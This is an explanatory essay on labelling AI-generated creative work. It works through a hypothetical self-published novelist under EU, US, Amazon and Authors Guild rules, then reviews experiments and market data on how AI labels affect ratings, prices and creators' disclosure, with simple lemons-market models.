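Suppose a novelist writes a 90,000-word fantasy and then has a chatbot rewrite 30,000 words of it, changing the style and some events. She self-publishes it with a cover that an image generator made from her prompt.

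| Rule | The rewritten third | The AI-generated cover |
|---|---|---|
| EU marking | The AI company must mark it | The AI company must mark it |
| EU labelling | No label, because the book is fiction | No label for a dragon; a realistic person might need one |
| US copyright | She owns what survives of her own expression, but not the AI's additions | No copyright if she contributed only prompts |
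| Amazon | Probably AI-assisted, so no disclosure | She must tell Amazon |
| Authors Guild certificate | Too much AI text, so the book doesn't qualify | Makes no difference |
| Bandcamp, if this were an album | A third could well be "substantial" | The ban covers only music and audio |
| China, if she posts the book online | She should declare it | She should declare it |

Her 60,000 untouched words have full US copyright, and so does her original draft of the other 30,000. Copying the rewritten chapters might still infringe her rights if the copy included characters, scenes or phrases from that draft. To register the published version, she would have to disclaim the AI's contribution, which could be hard to separate from her own unless she had kept the draft.

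The cover could change her duties more than the text does. A photorealistic portrait of a woman on a Paris street might count as a deepfake, though readers don't usually expect a fantasy cover to show a real scene. If it counted as one, the lighter rule for artistic works would probably let her put the notice in the book's description or on the back cover. A dragon in a painted style would need no notice, even though AI's share of the work would be the same.

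She could also voluntarily label the book with the EU icons. "AI + MODIFIED" would fit the rewritten chapters, and "AI + GENERATED" would fit the cover. Putting either icon on the book without explanation would mislead readers about the rest of the book.

If she restored her original 30,000 words, the novel would qualify for the Authors Guild's certificate, even with the AI-generated cover. It would still qualify if a chatbot had invented the whole plot, provided she had written every sentence. Amazon wouldn't require her to disclose that the plot came from a chatbot, and she would own the copyright in her text.

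Now suppose she restores her draft and has AI translate the whole novel into German. The EU guidelines don't require the AI company to mark the translation, but Amazon requires her to declare it as AI-generated. In the United States she would still own the underlying novel, but probably not the AI's choice of German words. The Authors Guild treats a translation as a separate work with its own certificate, so only her English edition could carry the "Human Authored" mark.

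## Does a label change what buyers pay and what makers admit?

People usually rate a story, song or picture slightly lower when they learn that AI made it, but it is less clear whether they also pay less for it. Projects on Kickstarter and computer games on Steam seem to lose buyers when their makers disclose AI use. Yet in the best experiment with real stakes, readers offered as much for a story with an AI label as for the same story without one. Many makers seem to expect an AI label to lower the price, and most of those who use AI don't tell their readers.

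### The same work under different labels

In the largest set of experiments, Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Robert Seamans showed poems and stories to 27,491 people. They told some participants that AI had written the text and others that a person had, so any difference in ratings came from the label. Across 16 experiments, the AI label lowered ratings by an average of 6.2%, according to Michigan Ross, Berg's business school. The researchers tried to remove this penalty by changing the style of the stories, praising AI's abilities and giving the AI a name, but nothing worked reliably (Dolan, 2026, *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*).

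When participants believed a person had written a story with the help of AI, they judged it as harshly as if AI had written it alone. This happened even with prize-winning stories by human authors. The label didn't show how much the AI had done, so participants may have assumed it did most of the writing.

Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, found no reliable penalty. Each of their 254 American participants read one of two 200-word stories by Claude, with a human author's name, with Claude's name or with no author line. *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (2025) made a similar comparison with 178 listeners, some of whom believed they were hearing film soundtracks:

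| | Human label (or "soundtrack") | No label | AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories: average rating out of 7 | 4.72 | 4.37 | 4.52 |
| Stories: typical guess at the writing time | 148 minutes | 75 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Music: average liking | 3.15 | 2.89 | 2.87 |

The story results don't really conflict with the larger experiments. A drop from 4.72 to 4.52 is about 4%, close to the 6.2% average, but Todasco and Cesare had too few readers to tell a drop that small from chance. They did find a very large effect on how much work people thought had gone into the story, and people who guessed a longer writing time tended to enjoy it more. They also excluded 43 of their 300 participants for failing to recall the author line, and shoppers could easily miss a small notice on a shop page too.

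In the music experiment, the AI label made no difference compared with no label. Listeners favored music presented as a soundtrack, perhaps because they associated soundtracks with professional composers. In a smaller experiment with calm music, 41% of listeners preferred the AI track when the labels were correct and 72% when the researchers had swapped them, according to *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (2025).

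The same pattern holds for pictures. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews experiments in which people rated the same paintings lower for beauty and worth when they thought AI had made them. In one experiment, people did this even though they said they couldn't tell AI and human works apart.

### Do people pay less?

In a survey for *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work. They didn't have to spend any money to say so, and people may like to think of themselves as supporting artists.

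In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) tested whether readers act on such preferences. They gave 654 Americans the first part of a story that GPT-4 had written in the style of the author Jason Brown. Half the readers believed Brown had written it, and the rest knew that ChatGPT had. Abel and Johnson then asked how much of a 50-cent bonus each reader would give up, and how many minutes they would spend typing out text, to read the ending.

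A random draw decided how much typing readers had to do to get the ending. Anyone whose stated limit was at least that high did the typing and read the ending, so readers had no reason to understate what it was worth to them. The draw came out as one minute, but readers had to state their limits before they knew that.

Readers who knew about the AI rated the story 0.28 standard deviations lower, but both groups offered about the same amount of money and work for the ending. The average payment offered was about 18 cents in both groups, with a difference of only 0.2 cents. Even the 36.6% who said they would have paid more for a human story, or less for an AI one, offered about the same under either label. In one of the experiments by Raj and colleagues, readers could give up a 10-cent bonus to read another sample, and the AI label made no clear difference to how many did.

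This is good evidence against a large discount, but not against a moderate one. Abel and Johnson can rule out a drop of more than 0.18 standard deviations. Offers were limited to between 0 and 50 cents, so that is at most about 4 cents, which would still be almost a quarter of the average offer. Their readers had also started the story and wanted to know how it ended. Buyers may react differently when they are choosing between two unread novels, or when they want friends to see that they buy human work.

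Kickstarter, where people fund projects before they exist, provides evidence from much larger payments. Since August 2023, it has required creators to explain how they use AI. *How to Disclose?* (Wang and Liang, 2026) used difference-in-differences to compare projects that involved AI with other projects, before and after the rule. The AI projects raised 39.8% less money and attracted 23.9% fewer backers, which suggests that the average backer also pledged about a fifth less.

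The loss was larger when creators relied more on AI, which suggests that at least some buyers distinguish AI-assisted from AI-generated work. The loss was smaller when creators gave specific, believable explanations, but gushing about AI made it worse. In Wang and Liang's follow-up experiments, people who read about heavier AI use thought the creator was less competent.

The 39.8% may not be entirely due to disclosure. Wang and Liang identified AI projects by keywords, so many of these creators had presumably mentioned AI before the rule. The figure would also include the effect of anything else that hurt AI projects from late 2023, such as growing hostility to AI art or a rush of weak projects. Kickstarter funds gadgets and software too, so the figure isn't a good estimate for novels or illustrations.

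Steam has required developers to disclose AI-generated content on a game's shop page since January 2024, according to fragwyz's *Three years of AI on Steam*. Digital Citizen's *Steam Games That Disclose AI Use May Sell Far Less* reports on an analysis of nearly 10,000 games from 2025, which used the number of reviews as a rough measure of sales. Games with a disclosure averaged four reviews in their first month, 43% fewer than the average of seven for other games. PC Gamer's *Data analyst finds AI stigma on Steam* gives a drop of around 53%. The analysts accounted for genre, developer experience and publisher support, but not for everything that makes a game good, so studios that use AI may simply make games that fewer people want.

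AI labels don't always reduce sales. Lee's *When AI Disclosure Backfires* describes an experiment in which 21,824 participants saw summaries of customer reviews. An AI label reduced purchases when the summary included both good and bad points, but increased them when it included only good ones. People probably read review summaries for information and novels for pleasure, so this result is a weak guide to creative work.

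The Kickstarter results and Abel and Johnson's results could both be right if buyers use a label mainly to guess the quality of work they can't inspect. A Kickstarter backer has only the creator's description, whereas Abel and Johnson's readers had already read half the story. A label on a self-published novel might therefore matter less to someone who has read the preview.

Nobody can yet use Amazon's sales to test how an AI label affects buyers, because Amazon doesn't show shoppers which authors have declared AI use. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that this lack of disclosure may help AI novels compete, but say they don't have the data to show it. Deezer's streaming figures can't isolate the effect of a label either, because Deezer both labels AI songs and leaves them out of its recommendations.

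### Why makers stay silent

Suppose readers would pay £12 for a human-authored novel and £4 for an AI-generated one, and they assume that any novel without a label is human. A publisher with an AI novel earns £4 a copy if she discloses and £12 if she doesn't. Even if discovery would cost her all the money from the book, silence pays unless the chance of being caught, *q*, is more than two in three:

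12 × (1 − q) > 4

If discovery also cost her £28 of future income for every copy sold, a one-in-five chance of being discovered would be enough to make disclosure as profitable as concealment, because (0.8 × £12) − (0.2 × £28) = £4. Authors with long careers therefore have more reason to be honest than those who can start again under a new pen name.

*When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) models this choice more fully. In the model, a platform gains from a disclosure rule only if AI makes moderately good work and saves a moderate amount of money. If AI work is poor, the rule mainly discourages people from using AI and doesn't improve their work. If AI work is very good, some creators avoid AI because of the label and produce worse work. Creators as a group lose from the rule even when the platform gains. These results depend on assumptions about how viewers react,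 and the model hasn't been fitted to a real platform.

Newspapers rarely disclose AI use, at least in the United States. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* used Pangram to check about 186,000 articles from the summer of 2025 and flagged 9.1% as partly or fully AI-generated. The researchers, who included Pangram staff, then examined 200 flagged articles by hand. Only seven disclosed any AI use, and 186 of the 200 news outlets had no public policy on it. Some flagged articles were probably human drafts polished with AI, and their writers may not have thought this needed a notice.

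Novelists, too, seldom disclose their use of AI. In BookBub's *How Authors Are Thinking About AI*, 74% of the authors who used AI said they didn't tell their readers, which is about a third of all the authors surveyed. But the most common use was research, and some didn't disclose it because AI wrote none of the text. One author said it was nobody's business and that many authors don't disclose a ghostwriter.

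Some authors hide their use of AI to protect sales. Coral Hart, who has published many AI-written romances, doesn't disclose AI use under her current pen names because of the stigma, according to a news report that Currier quotes. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Why Authors Aren't Disclosing AI Use* (2026) argues that academic authors have more practical reasons, since the rules are unclear and complying takes hours of extra work with no reward.

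### The market when buyers can't tell

Readers won't go on paying £12 for unlabelled novels once they realise that many are AI-generated. If half are, and readers can't tell which, an unlabelled novel is worth £8 to them on average:

(0.5 × £12) + (0.5 × £4) = £8

An author who needs £10 a copy to make writing worthwhile leaves the market, even though readers would pay £12 if they knew she had written the book. Her exit raises the share of AI novels, which lowers the price again. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described this problem in the used-car market, where buyers can't recognise the bad cars, known as lemons.

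Here is how it might continue with 50 human novels and 50 AI novels. Of the human authors, 20 need £10 a copy, 15 need £7.50 and 15 need £5:

| Human novels | AI novels | Price | Who leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | £8.00 | The 20 authors who need £10 |
| 30 | 50 | £7.00 | The 15 authors who need £7.50 |
| 15 | 50 | £5.85 | Nobody |

35 of the 50 human authors have left, though the market hasn't collapsed completely. AI publishers now earn £5.85 for novels that would sell for £4 if readers knew they were AI-generated, so they gain from the remaining human authors' work.

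So far, established authors haven't left in such numbers, judging by Reimers and Waldfogel's counts of new books. Many novelists write for reasons other than money, and a finished e-book costs almost nothing to keep on sale. The example may fit illustrators and copywriters better, because they have to do new work for each commission and can stop when the fee is too low.

### What could keep human authors in the market?

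A known name can solve the problem for an established author. If readers trust that she writes her own books, they will pay £12 for the next one whatever else is on sale. A first-time novelist has no such reputation, so she gets the £8. Chakrabarty and colleagues point out that AI pen names can build a following too, so a name is a weaker guarantee than it seems.

If readers pay more for human novels because they expect them to be better, reviews can help them find good books without knowing who wrote them, and a good AI novel will earn more than £4. But if readers care about supporting a person or hearing about a real life, they need to know whether a person wrote the book, which a five-star review doesn't show.

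A certificate can help with both problems, depending on how many people lie to get one. Suppose all 50 human authors certify their novels and five of the 50 AI publishers do so dishonestly. A certified novel is worth:

((50 × £12) + (5 × £4)) ÷ 55 ≈ £11.27

The author who needs £10 stays in the market if the certificate costs her less than £1.27 a copy. If 25 AI publishers lie, the price falls to £9.33 and she leaves. The certificate keeps her in only if no more than about a third of the AI publishers lie. The Authors Guild's "Human Authored" mark relies on authors' promises, so its value to honest authors depends on whether liars fear being caught.

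In theory, a good certificate makes further labels unnecessary, because human authors would all certify their books and readers would assume that any book without a certificate was AI-generated. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) notes that this process often stops partway in real markets. For example, makers of healthier foods tended to volunteer nutrition information while others often did not, and mandatory labels then changed what people bought. Many human authors may never hear of a certificate, or may not bother to get one.

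The problem also disappears if buyers don't care whether a person or an AI wrote the book. If a reader would pay £12 for either kind of novel, uncertainty doesn't lower the price. The human author can still lose out to an AI publisher whose very low costs let it charge £3, but a label won't help her. Abel and Johnson's results suggest that many readers may care less about authorship than surveys imply.

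### Should AI work carry a label?

Labels can make light AI use look like heavy use, which is the most practical objection to them. In June 2026 players spotted a notice on the Steam page for a remake of the game *Tomb Raider* saying that the developers had used AI tools for some early exploration and temporary material. There was still an outcry, according to Techdirt's *‘Tomb Raider’ Remake Developed Using Some AI, Everyone Freaks, Crystal Dynamics Responds* (2026). *More Human or More AI?* (2026) cites research in which an "AI-generated" label made people less willing to believe or share news headlines because they assumed that no human had been involved.

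The Kickstarter results support more detailed disclosure. But mentioning a human isn't enough, since Raj and colleagues found the same penalty for a person using AI as for AI alone. The reason for using AI may matter too. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites a study by Li and Lu in which people responded better to AI-generated news images when told that AI was used to protect privacy than when told it was used to save money. A publisher that generated a cover to avoid paying an illustrator therefore has little to gain from disclosing its reason.

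Labelling some AI work may also lead people to assume that everything else is human. A rule that most makers ignore could then help the dishonest ones. The experiments give mixed evidence for this. Readers of unlabelled stories guessed a writing time of 75 minutes, compared with six minutes for AI, so most probably imagined a human author. But they didn't rate those stories any higher, and listeners liked unlabelled music no more than music with an AI label. Wu and colleagues also cite a study of news labels in which unlabelled misinformation gained no extra credibility. Shops could reduce the risk by writing "not declared" instead of leaving the space blank.

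Labels also harm honest makers the most. *Unspectacular Feed* cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI, whether voluntarily or because they had to. An illustrator who admits using AI for a background may lose a commission to a rival who used it for the whole picture and didn't disclose it.

Supporters of labels can answer that this is a reason to enforce the rules rather than drop them. Enforcement may become easier now that EU law requires AI companies to mark their output. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a report that hiding AI use is about to become much harder. But a watermark can't show how much of the work a person did, so an illustrator who used AI lightly could still be treated like someone who generated everything.

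The deeper disagreement is about what a buyer is paying for. A label can do harm if buyers are paying only for the words on the page, because readers enjoy the same story less after learning that AI wrote it. But if they are also paying for a person to have written it, hiding AI use is like selling factory pottery as handmade. In a YouGov poll published by Black Château Enterprises (2025), 56% of respondents said they always want to know before reading whether AI was used at any stage of a book. Buyers are entitled to care about that even if their own ratings suggest they can't tell the difference.

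Labelling human work instead of AI work would avoid some of these problems. Authors who want the higher price would have a reason to apply and keep records, and an author who used AI only to check her grammar wouldn't have to put a warning on her book. The music results also suggest that people may reward a human maker more than they penalise AI. But human authors would have to prove that their work is their own, including those with the least time to apply or money for the fee, and readers still wouldn't know whether an unlabelled book was written by a person.
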